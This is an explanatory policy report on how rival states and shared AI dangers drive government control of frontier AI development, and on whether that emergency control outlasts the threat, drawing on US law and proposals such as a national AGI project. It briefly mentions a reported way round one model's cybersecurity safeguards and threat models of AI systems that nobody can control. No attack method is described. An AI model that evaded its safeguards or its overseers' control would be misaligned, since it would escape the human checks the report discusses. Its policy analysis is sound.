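# How outside threats shape the control of AI development, and whether emergency control outlasts them

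## What external threat, emergency control and persistence mean

Governments have long tightened control over industries they thought vital to national survival, and in the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) became one of those industries. The two main reasons officials and company executives give for tighter control are that a rival state might build the most capable systems first and that AI might become dangerous to every country at once. Does either kind of outside threat concentrate control over AI development, and does that control end when the threat does?

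An external threat is a danger from outside the group that a government governs. Emergency control is control over AI development that someone justifies by such a threat, even if no one has declared an emergency. "Emergency power" is a narrower term for legal authority that a government gains or expands because officials say a danger exists. For example, a defence ministry that rewrites its software contracts because of a foreign rival exercises emergency control without using an emergency power.

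Control becomes more concentrated when fewer people decide what companies build, who may use it and who may know about it. Oversight means the checks that legislatures, courts, inspectors, auditors and the public place on those people. It may weaken as control becomes more concentrated, or it may survive. A government that takes decisions away from companies but still answers to courts is very different from one that answers to nobody.

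### Rivals, common dangers and perceived threats

An external threat can be a rival state or a danger common to all states. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a typical American list of rivals: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A rival is dangerous because of what it might do with a lead in technology, so the natural response is to move faster and to keep chips, models and know-how out of its reach. The usual example of a common danger is an AI system that no one can control. Such a system would harm the rival too, moving faster may make that harm more likely, and knowledge of how to prevent an accident is worth sharing with the rival. A common danger may also last longer, because a treaty or a change of regime can end a rivalry, but nobody can un-invent a method for building a dangerous system.

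Actual measures often mix the two. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) made by the American AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's account, reported in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited one model's use for cybersecurity tasks. The order applied only to foreign nationals, although a person of any nationality could exploit such a flaw.

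Officials' alarm about a threat may not match how serious it is. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, scholars of the "Copenhagen School" of international relations, explain how an issue comes to count as a threat. They use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The process has four steps, which the student website E-International Relations describes similarly. First, a speaker with some standing, such as a minister, takes up an issue. Second, the speaker claims that it threatens the survival of something the listeners value, which the theory calls the referent object. Third, an audience accepts the claim. Fourth, the authorities may break normal procedures. For example, a minister might tell parliament that the country will lose its independence if it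 comes second in AI. If parliament agrees, the ministry might then classify research that laboratories would otherwise have published.

The theory treats the claim as a speech act, an utterance that is itself an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison with "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship". The claim can therefore succeed or fail whether or not the danger exists. Speakers cannot securitize whatever they like, because the audience can reject the claim.

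Critics find the theory weakest on that last point. Stritzel (2007) argued that it is vague and has internal tensions, and *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article from the Israeli institute INSS, addresses the problem of identifying which audiences a speaker has to persuade. For AI, the candidates include legislators, judges, voters and the engineers whose work the government needs. American law complicates this further because it often lets the president act first and leaves Congress to object afterwards. Later writers, often grouped as the Paris School, think security spreads through surveillance tools and routine office procedure as well as through dramatic moments.

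Members of the Copenhagen School also feared that the language of security would invite escalating responses outside legal and political limits, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). Its example is the security dilemma, in which one state takes precautions, other states cannot tell whether these are defensive and take their own, and everyone ends up less safe. In that situation, emergency control helps to sustain the threat that justifies it. If control depends more on belief in a danger than on the danger itself, it can also outlast the danger, or end while the danger remains because the audience has lost interest.

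### Forms of control, from agreement to ownership

"Control" can mean anything from a request to a seizure. The table ranks seven forms by how many decisions each takes away from an AI company.

| Form | What the government can do to an AI company | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Ask it to share information, work with competitors or submit models for testing | Whether to join and whether to stay |
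| Procurement terms | Set conditions on the models the government buys, and drop a supplier that refuses | Whether to sell to the government, and how it treats other customers |
| Compelled reporting | Demand test results, training plans or security details | What to build and whom to serve |
| Export control | Require a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals | What to build, and domestic sales if it can tell its users apart |
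| Compelled production | Put government orders first, force it to accept a contract, or direct where its services go | Its remaining research and business |
| Direct command | Set research goals, staffing, secrecy and release dates through a chain of authority | How to carry out instructions; it may keep its shares and profits |
| Ownership | Hold the company, its models or its data centres as public property | Whatever the state as owner leaves to managers |

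The core of "state command" in this report is direct command, in which the government directs frontier AI work through a chain of authority, whether or not it owns the companies. Ownership comes last in the ranking because an owner can in principle decide everything, but the ranking is rough at that end. A government with a small shareholding may have less control than one that holds no shares but gives orders. A government may also own the equipment and leave the companies alone. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration's 2027 budget request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

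The ranking does not measure commercial damage either. Anthropic responded to the June order by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, rather than separating users by nationality. A compelled-production order that only gave the military priority would have disrupted most customers far less.

Governments combine these forms, sometimes within one statute. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, lets the president prioritise, direct and finance private production for national defense. It also allows voluntary agreements with industry, which President Trump used for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, the numbers that make up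 a trained model. The original act also let the government requisition property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953.

### How three US legal tools start, operate and end

If nobody acts, a declared national emergency ends on its next anniversary, most of the DPA expires on a date written into the law, and an export-control order stays in force. Of the differences between the three tools, this one bears most directly on whether control lasts.

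To declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must issue a proclamation, send it to Congress immediately, and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The declaration only activates powers that other statutes provide, and the president must specify which of them he will use, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. President George W. Bush's proclamation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, named nine provisions on the armed forces and the Coast Guard.

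The text of the act, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* reprints, provides three ways out:

- Congress can enact a joint resolution. That needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, two-thirds of each house.
- The president can issue a second proclamation.
- The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, within the 90 days before, publishes a notice that it continues and sends the notice to Congress.

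Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* record examples of the first two. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023, and President Biden ended a 2019 emergency at the southern border by proclamation in January 2021. The act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses appear to treat the vote as optional.

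Some effects of an emergency remain even after a clean ending, because termination does not affect unfinished proceedings or the rights, duties and penalties that arose while the emergency lasted. When Biden ended the border emergency, he still had to give departments 60 days to plan what to do with the redirected money and the border wall contracts.

An order under the DPA does not require a declared emergency. Title I, which contains the act's main powers of compulsion, lets the president or an agency acting for him require a company to put a government contract ahead of its other work whenever he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without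 appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

The law is unsettled on how much the government can demand of an AI company under the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the government's power to have its orders for an existing product filled first is well established, but that courts have hardly tested its powers to force a contract on a company or allocate its services. By default a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, though the Commerce Department can override both refusals. Much therefore depends on how the product is defined. If the military wanted a model without the company's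 contractual ban on certain uses, the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and the company could argue that it sells no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government in this case. A demand that the company retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions looks much more like an order for a new product, which the statute does not clearly authorise. It would also raise the question of whether training choices are protected speech. A company that ignores an order risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene.

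A single DPA order ends when the company has performed it or the government withdraws it. The act itself has a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It has had one from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest renewal moved the date only from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the stopgap law containing it on September 3, The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported. If the act lapses, agencies can no longer issue new priority contracts or add priority status to old ones. Existing priority contracts continue, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*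 says agencies can arguably keep placing new orders under them.

An export-control order needs neither a declared emergency nor a vote. The Commerce Department normally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, and it can notify a single company that a particular product now requires a licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. For AI, the company also has to trace indirect access, for example through another firm's software that passes requests to the model automatically. The restriction lasts until the department withdraws it, but a licence lifts it for whoever receives one.

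### Four measures of persistence

In writing on emergencies, the ratchet effect is the claim that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. A measure's residue is whatever remains of it after it formally ends. Testing either idea requires specifying what is supposed to remain, and four things can be checked separately.

The simplest test of whether emergency control persists is whether the legal power still exists, which anyone can look up. Another is whether officials still use it, which can be measured by counting orders, directives and contracts. The results can differ for decades. Rozenshtein cites the former military judge James Baker for the finding that the government has barely used the Defense Production Act's allocation power since the Korean War, though it remains law. Baker also observes that having a power available can give officials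 enough leverage to get a result without invoking it, so a low count may greatly understate their control.

The third measure is size, meaning whether an agency's staff or spending stays above its earlier trend. The fourth covers secrecy, precedents and habits. These are the hardest to count, but evidence includes how many documents remain classified, whether later orders cite earlier ones, and whether contract clauses from the crisis have become standard. Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI companies shows why they should be measured separately. Use of the rule stopped after President Trump repealed the order behind it at the start of his second term, but the underlying power in the DPA and a precedent for applying it to AI remained. Rozenshtein points out that a company now finds it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

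Size is where mistakes come easily, because the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose an agency spends 10 before a crisis, 40 at its peak and 15 afterwards. Measured from the peak, spending has given back 25 of the 30 it gained, which looks like a return to normal. Measured from the starting point it is half as large again. Neither comparison settles the matter, since the agency might have grown anyway. The residue is the difference between what it spends now and what the old trend would have produced by now:

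residue = 15 − (level on the old trend)

If the old trend would have taken spending to 11, the residue is 4 and the crisis had a lasting effect. If the old trend would have taken spending to 15 anyway, the residue is zero and there is no persistence, even though spending never returned to 10.

The choice of unit matters as much. The Senate Appropriations Committee described its 2027 defense recommendation as the largest in US history, adjusted for inflation, and in the same passage put it at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. A reader could cite the first comparison as evidence of a ratchet and the second as evidence against one. Government work on AI is even harder to judge. The industry is growing so fast that almost any office dealing with it would have grown without a crisis, and few such offices existed long enough before one to show a trend.

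Emergency control persists, in the sense used here, only if it outlasts the danger that prompted it. Official records are of limited help in judging whether it has. When Biden renewed the September 11 emergency in 2023, his notice gave as its reason that "the terrorist threat continues", and a president who wants to keep a power will generally make a similar claim. A fair test needs a threat that independent observers agree has ended. The AI rivalry between the United States and China has not ended, so for now evidence on whether control outlasts the threat has to come from older emergencies and from the few AI measures that governments have already withdrawn.

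## Whether rivalry calls for state command or for freedom for AI companies

American officials and analysts who agree that China is racing the United States to build the most capable AI disagree about what the government should do. One camp wants the government to direct the work, arguing that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies and should not control anything so powerful. The other wants the government to stay out of the way because it thinks the fastest country will win and officials slow things down. Both camps write about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals or beats people at all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which means AI much smarter than any human.

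### Proposals for a government project

The best-known case for state command comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects opinion in Washington to turn as it did on COVID-19 in early 2020. Officials ignored that fast-growing danger until it frightened them, and Congress then approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The trigger for AI might be a system that helps novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories.

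Aschenbrenner does not think the government has to own anything. The laboratories might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the state. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. The state would command the work directly, but the companies would still have private shareholders. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also defends it as the only sane option.

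In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels under the Defense Production Act. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained that this rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips, space in existing data centres, the companies' models and even electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize property. He thought this came close to command over every resource that officials considered necessary.

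Ball's main complaint was that the commission gave no reasons. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and he suspected that someone had inserted the idea to see how the public would react. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they voted on 32 recommendations at once, so the vote is weak evidence of how closely they had examined this one. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is a reason for a country to want to be first, but not for expecting a government programme to get there sooner than the companies, which were already ahead.

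Ball also doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. Armies depend on electricity and computers, but nobody thinks of either as a weapon or would have set up a Manhattan Project to obtain it. Some of his other doubts now look mistaken. In 2024 he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, but Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. His question about the comparison is still open, because a technology can improve every weapon an army has without being a single device that one project could finish and lock away.

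### Theft of model weights

Aschenbrenner considers the risk of theft a sufficient argument for state command by itself. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished system without paying to train it, so an American lead could vanish overnight. The thief could also ignore the original developer's safety precautions. In January 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS pointed out that China has a particular motive to steal weights because export controls limit its access to the chips needed for training.

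Aschenbrenner believes that no private company could withstand Chinese intelligence services working at full strength. His proposals include extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside sealed facilities built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and government protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives security similar prominence, covering buildings, hardware supply chains, energy and personnel before it discusses the project's chain of command and ownership.

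The claim that companies need help is well supported. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

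There is much less public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two recent cases, neither of which involved copying a model. A court convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the forecast is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

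Even if the danger is as great as he says, a government can protect AI companies without commanding them. CNAS wanted the government to develop security standards with the companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility and should no longer be a private business decision. A government could accept that responsibility and still let the companies decide what to build and whom to serve.

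*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, raises a related objection. Merging the laboratories might bring stronger government protection, but it would also create one extremely valuable target and give rivals more reason to attack it. The government could instead help several laboratories with their defences. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the measures he has in mind are too invasive for an ordinary company, since a firm whose staff work under surveillance in a sealed building is already part of the defence establishment in most important respects. The same measures would also hinder the United States in the race. Many people at American AI companies are not US citizens, and Ball asked whether a national project would let them stay.

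### Who should hold the chain of command

Aschenbrenner also makes an argument for state command that doesn't depend on the threat of espionage. He thinks superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies put their weapons under elected governments. He therefore regards private control as the radical proposal. In his view, the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days. By contrast, courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have been tested for centuries. He adds that nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies build their own.

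Forethought disagreed and tentatively concluded that centralising AI development would be a mistake, mainly because a single project would remove the limits that competing laboratories place on one another and give the only frontier system to whoever controls the executive branch. When laboratories compete, customers can leave and each company can expose another's failures. Whether centralising is the greater danger depends largely on whether a president is more likely to misuse the state's model than a company executive is to misuse the company's. The argument about long-established institutions is also weaker if AI lets a leader do without the soldiers and officials who could once constrain leaders by refusing orders.

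Aschenbrenner sees part of the problem. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He also admits that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate.

Hastings-Woodhouse has tried to do so, without taking a position on whether centralisation is wise. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. One team would manage risks and another would measure them, so that nobody assessed their own work. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could remain anonymous by having a representative argue their case. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a US intelligence system dating from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time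 that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These measures would help an honest leadership learn about trouble early but would do less against a dishonest one, because most of the people checking the project would work inside it, and secrecy would keep out the press and much of the judiciary. The board is the main exception, and its independence would depend on Congress.

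Aschenbrenner expects some of the control to end. Once the initial danger has passed, he writes, companies will develop civilian uses on their own, as Boeing went from building bombers with the military to selling the 707 airliner. The government would permanently control the military uses. He gives no test for deciding that the danger is over, and in his account the people running the project would be best placed to judge.

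### Whether a project would win the race or worsen it

State command might also make AI development safer. Competing laboratories may all cut corners because each fears that another will get ahead. A single authority could instead "spend some of our lead", as Aschenbrenner puts it, by delaying a training run while researchers investigate a warning sign. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay for three months because tests of a model's reliability look ambiguous, or to press on because, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights. He is confident that startups would make such decisions worse than a government would, but not that a government would make them well.

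Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind an American project to build superintelligence undermine the case for it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China has strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by force if necessary. That could start a war between great powers. Both sides also have reason to rush, which makes it more likely that someone builds a system nobody can control. If the project succeeds, whoever controls the superintelligence would have power over the American public as well as over China, which could damage liberal democracy.

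Their paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The following made-up payoffs to one country show the difference.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

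Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above two-thirds. Restraint therefore makes sense if inspections can make each side fairly sure that the other is holding back. But if winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3p + 2. That is more than 4p at any probability, so racing is better even if each side is certain that the other will hold back.

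The disagreement is therefore about whether one rival winning alone would be better or worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it would be worse, because the winner might still be unable to control its system. Aschenbrenner believes that a clear democratic lead would allow enough time to make the system safe. Neither side has evidence from a comparable case, and the answer depends heavily on how hard superintelligence will be to control.

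In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a third conclusion, that the state should have a strong security role in AI without running the laboratories. They expect that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They reject an American Manhattan Project because it would invite such sabotage. Instead, the state would prepare to deter and sabotage hostile projects, keep chips and weights away from terrorists, and secure domestic chip production. The proposal relies on governments reading one another's intentions correctly, and a state might mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a bid for dominance.

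Aschenbrenner would secure a lead before negotiating. He proposes a close alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. Other countries, including autocracies, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it. Katzke and Futerman would negotiate instead of trying for a lead.

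The United States might not even win a race between governments. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and concentrate its chips there whenever its leaders decided to. If central direction is what China does best, the United States would give up an advantage by copying it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project at least keep the option of abandoning the race and assign a team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement. That advice may be hard to follow, since a programme that Congress had funded to win the race would employ many people with reasons to continue.

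### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Katzke expect the government to gain control of AI development through "soft nationalization", without ever launching a grand project. Officials start with the national security problem in front of them and use whichever policy levers are strong enough to deal with it and legally and politically feasible. If the problem grows, they add more levers, with full ownership as a last resort.

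Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of levers that officials could use to control AI laboratories. Officials could monitor a laboratory's daily operations or appoint people to manage them. They could restrict who may buy a model, what it may do and how much computing power a company may use to train one. They could also vet employees, classify research or take shares in the company. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to something close to state command, so no clear line separates regulation from nationalization.

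The two writers think a complete government takeover is unlikely for several reasons. More than a trillion dollars of private money had gone into the industry, and the laboratories inside companies such as Google are closely integrated with the rest of the business. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition drives innovation. In one of their scenarios, the government buys a company outright in 2035, after a biotechnology startup's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, but leaves the rest of the industry in private hands.

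A sceptic could reply that officials would find the money and legal authority to overcome these obstacles if they came to believe that the country's survival was at stake. Cheng and Katzke accept that this is possible but expect alarm to build over several years, during which officials would try the milder tools. Aschenbrenner's defence contractors and "voluntary" mergers also leave ownership alone, so his account differs from theirs mainly in speed and in whether one authority ends up in charge of the whole field. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible link between the two accounts, in which the government might use the Defense Production Act to take up so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this.

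Events in 2026 fit the gradual version better. The state owned neither of Anthropic's two models, yet both were offline worldwide for 18 days after the Commerce Department's June order, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). President Trump's June 2 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports. By October, however, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose rules the administration had not published.

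Gradual control may also be harder to end. Congress can close a national project, which has a founding law, a budget and a director, but a collection of contract terms, informal promises and security clearances has no single end date. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes recent American measures as hasty and often half-reversed, but adds that "something usually sticks". This is his impression, and he has not counted cases. He thinks the state will inevitably take more control of frontier AI, and he wants security measures that distribute some of the power instead of leaving it all with intelligence agencies or political appointees.

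### The case for leaving companies free

The US government has mostly drawn the opposite lesson from the race. The introduction to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS (2025) reprinted with comments, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan concludes that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape".

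Aschenbrenner imagines a different kind of victory, in which one side builds a decisive system first and keeps it secret. The Action Plan envisions American products in use everywhere, which requires companies to sell widely and quickly. Secrecy and strict control of customers would protect the first kind of lead but damage the second.

The first argument for freedom is that a safety rule delays the American companies that obey it but not their Chinese competitors, so each month spent on compliance shortens the American lead by a month. Vice President Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The companies agree, and OpenAI has warned that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which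 supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these examples to criticise them. In November 2026 the White House used similar language, telling the Associated Press that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks would go along with "continued U.S. leadership" (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

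Supporters also say that competition produces better answers than planning. Nobody knows which technical approach will lead to AGI. Several companies can try several approaches at once, while a merged laboratory would need someone to choose among them, and Ball asked who that would be. Buchanan and Collins, in *The AI Grand Bargain*, attribute much of the American lead to a decade in which the government left the private sector on its own.

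Even advocates of state command have supplied evidence against it. Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant at the start of the American bomb effort, and that officials then ignored a British report on the bomb for months more. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission criticised Xi Jinping's "centralized top-down approach" in the same document that called for a Manhattan Project. The strongest argument in reply is that wartime governments have also achieved things no company would have attempted, including the bomb. But the bomb project had no commercial rivals, so it did not have to absorb companies that were already succeeding, as an AI project would.

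Abiri, a law professor, calls the argument for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that AI raises security problems, but he questions whether fewer rules would solve them. He finds that the argument depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules cause serious delay, and that the speed gained is worth more than the protection lost.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A government that permanently gives up safety rules for such a short lead makes a bad trade. But test scores can converge while differences in cost, reliability or military usefulness remain. A defender of deregulation can also argue that a shorter lead makes delays matter more. A rule that delays American companies by two months hardly matters if their lead is two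 years, but it uses up a third of a six-month lead.

That reply works only if a few months can be decisive. They might be if AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, as Aschenbrenner expects. But leaving the technology to private executives is hardest to defend in that situation. People who see AI as an ordinary if very important industry can defend private control more easily, but they have less reason to treat every month of delay as a national emergency.

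Abiri's evidence on whether rules cause delay comes mainly from research into environmental regulation, which has found generally small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. He also reports that companies say well-designed rules help them by reducing uncertainty. This evidence shows that regulation need not seriously harm an industry, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where the relevant rule might require a company to postpone a release until tests are complete. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, question whether testing and speed are opposed, because they argue that dominance in AI will require advances in understanding, testing and securing the models.

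Abiri argues that deregulation helps adversaries in the near term by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then lets knowledge of biological weapons spread, and eventually encourages companies to release systems they cannot control. American rules would not bind foreign developers, who might release the same capabilities anyway. This weakens the argument less while American companies lead, because their choices help determine when a dangerous capability first exists anywhere and what there is to steal.

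Critics also point to who benefits from talk of a race. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023) described how such talk helps large technology companies argue against regulation. Abiri agrees that companies like freedom from accountability and that politicians like simple stories. These motives are a reason to examine the claims closely, but they do not make the claims false. The camp that favours state command has interests too. Defence contractors would profit from multiyear contracts, and Axios noted that Aschenbrenner invests in AI.

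Some proposals combine the two positions. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research. They favour more transparency, and technology that would let distrustful countries verify an agreement, but oppose any new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. Like Aschenbrenner, they would use the lead to work on safety, but without a central authority deciding when to do so.

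### The shared premise and what each view predicts

Both camps assume that the rival is racing and that coming first matters a great deal. They disagree about what could make the United States lose its lead. Advocates of state command worry most about theft and disorder, while advocates of freedom for AI companies worry most about delay. As a result, they predict different responses from a government under pressure.

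| | State command | Soft nationalization | Freedom for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | Merge, or work under one chain of command | Stay separate, with more officials involved | Stay separate and compete |
| Testing and release | Project leaders decide | Officials add requirements where they see a security risk | Companies decide, and the government removes rules |
| Research findings | Largely secret | Secret in sensitive fields | Companies publish or sell as they choose |
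| Response when China catches up | More secrecy and central direction | A few more levers | Fewer rules and faster permits |

So far, the strongest version of state command has done poorly as a forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* as of May 21, 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Most of the political ones had not: the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a project, and export controls had loosened. Kannegieter (2024) and other critics had expected the technical assumptions to be the weak part instead. These results are interim, since some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028.

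The freedom view explains regulation better than the command view does. The Associated Press reported that the federal centre that tests frontier models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself. But the freedom view cannot easily explain the June order.

The last row of the table offers the best test because its predictions are opposites. The result may still be mixed, since a government frightened by Chinese progress could tighten control over who sees a model while relaxing the rules on how carefully a company tests it. A combined count would hide both changes, so anyone checking the predictions needs to count security controls and safety rules separately.

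The arguments for state command and for company freedom would both partly survive if China turned out not to be racing, or if the race ended. Companies could still say that competition produces better technology than planning does. Supporters of state command could no longer warn about falling behind, but they could still say that no private executive should control a system as powerful as a weapon. That would give officials who had taken control because of China another reason to keep it.

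## The case that emergency control outlasts its cause

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that officials who take control in an emergency tend to find new reasons to keep it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he followed the US federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression and argued that crises left it larger than it would otherwise have become. On the last page, he predicts that great crises will come again, and that when they do "governments almost certainly will gain new powers over economic and social affairs" (quoted by the blogger Lanke, 2014, in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*). Higgs is a libertarian and regards this as a loss of freedom, but someone who welcomes larger government could accept his account of how it grows.

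### Five phases of the ratchet

Higgs divides a crisis into five stages: pre-crisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and post-crisis normality. In normal times, organised opponents can block most proposals. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) compares this to a logjam on a river. Officials and interest groups use these periods to draft more ambitious plans and get the public used to them.

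Government power begins to expand when frightened people demand that the government do something, usually without knowing exactly what. Groups stop objecting to one another's plans in exchange for getting their own, so many measures pass at once. The president gains the most power because he can act alone and quickly. Many of the measures were sought before the emergency. Higgs, for example, describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of powers that the Justice Department had long wanted.

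During maturity, officials make the new controls work and defend their budgets, while the public gets used to the controls. Higgs remembers that young men he knew in the 1950s thought about the military draft much as they thought about drunk drivers, as a misfortune that might happen to anyone. Once the danger fades, people ask for normal life back and retrenchment begins. The government gives up some of its gains, then resumes its earlier growth from a higher starting point.

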